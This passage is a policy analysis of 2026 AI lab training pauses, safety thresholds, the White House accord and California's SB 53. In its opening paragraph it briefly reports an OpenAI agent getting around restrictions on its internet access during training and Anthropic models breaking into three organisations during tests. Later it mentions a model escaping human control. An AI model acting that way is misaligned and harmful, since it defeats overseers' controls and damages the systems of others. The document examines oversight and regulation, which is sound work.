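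OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed or stopped some of their work in 2026, mostly because of what their models had done or might do to computer systems. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, after the Hugging Face break-in and with Astra possibly nearing the Critical level for cybersecurity. It stopped more work in September after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training in August after finding that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

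The stated reasons for these pauses were incidents and hacking ability. OpenAI's capability threshold for cybersecurity played a part in its pauses, but the company did not attribute them to a finding of AGI or to its levels for self-improvement.

The delay Anthropic announced after its stock-market listing is a less clear case. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that Amodei delayed development of new models by six weeks. He said the decision was not linked to any known or suspected incident. The company will review the delay in January and extend it if it is dissatisfied with its progress. Anthropic had already moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and more than 100 others were to follow.

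The timing of the delay does not show that the threshold caused it. The delay came after Anthropic had declared the threshold met, but Amodei had been calling for slower progress since September, well before that declaration. His reported explanation does not settle whether the threshold was the cause. The policy requires a similar delay from a company with a clear lead, but Anthropic's voluntary delay does not show that it believes it has that lead.

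Incidents were effective triggers partly because they were easy to recognise. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken into its systems, and nobody had to estimate what would have happened without AI. Their disadvantage is that the company acts only after something has gone wrong. That was tolerable for a break-in that engineers could contain, but it would not be if the first clear sign were a pandemic or a model that had escaped human control.

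### Audits and laws

Companies and governments have begun to add outside checks that do not depend on a threshold. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to place independent evaluators inside the company unilaterally, but wants the rest of Amodei's plan for slower progress to apply across the industry. These evaluators start work by agreement with the company and could notice an acceleration before the next Risk Report, due by February 2027.

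The White House accord of 29 September also depends on agreement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord's title refers to "Super Intelligence", but these duties apply without anyone having to establish that a superintelligent system exists. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditor would not be breaking the law.

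The main duties in California's Senate Bill 53 are compulsory for developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must follow a published safety framework, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law does not require an independent audit. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and neither state's requirements depend on a finding of AGI.

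Revenue and computing power are much easier to verify than generality or the pace of research, and a company cannot escape the law by arguing about what intelligence means. But both measures are crude. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a model by two-thirds, from 2 × 10²⁶ operations to about 0.67 × 10²⁶, a new developer could build an equally capable model and fall below California's threshold. The large companies would still be covered because they have already trained bigger models.

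California's law may not make Anthropic's research-threshold duties enforceable either. Anthropic sets out its commitments under the law in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised this framework because it contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, California could penalise Anthropic for breaking its published rules on released models, but would have little to enforce when the company uses an unreleased model to build the next one. Calvin also objected to a draft federal bill, which Anthropic had shared with Congress, that would override significant parts of state law. Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticism of the company by pointing to costly decisions it had made for safety, including supporting SB 53 and delaying Claude Mythos.
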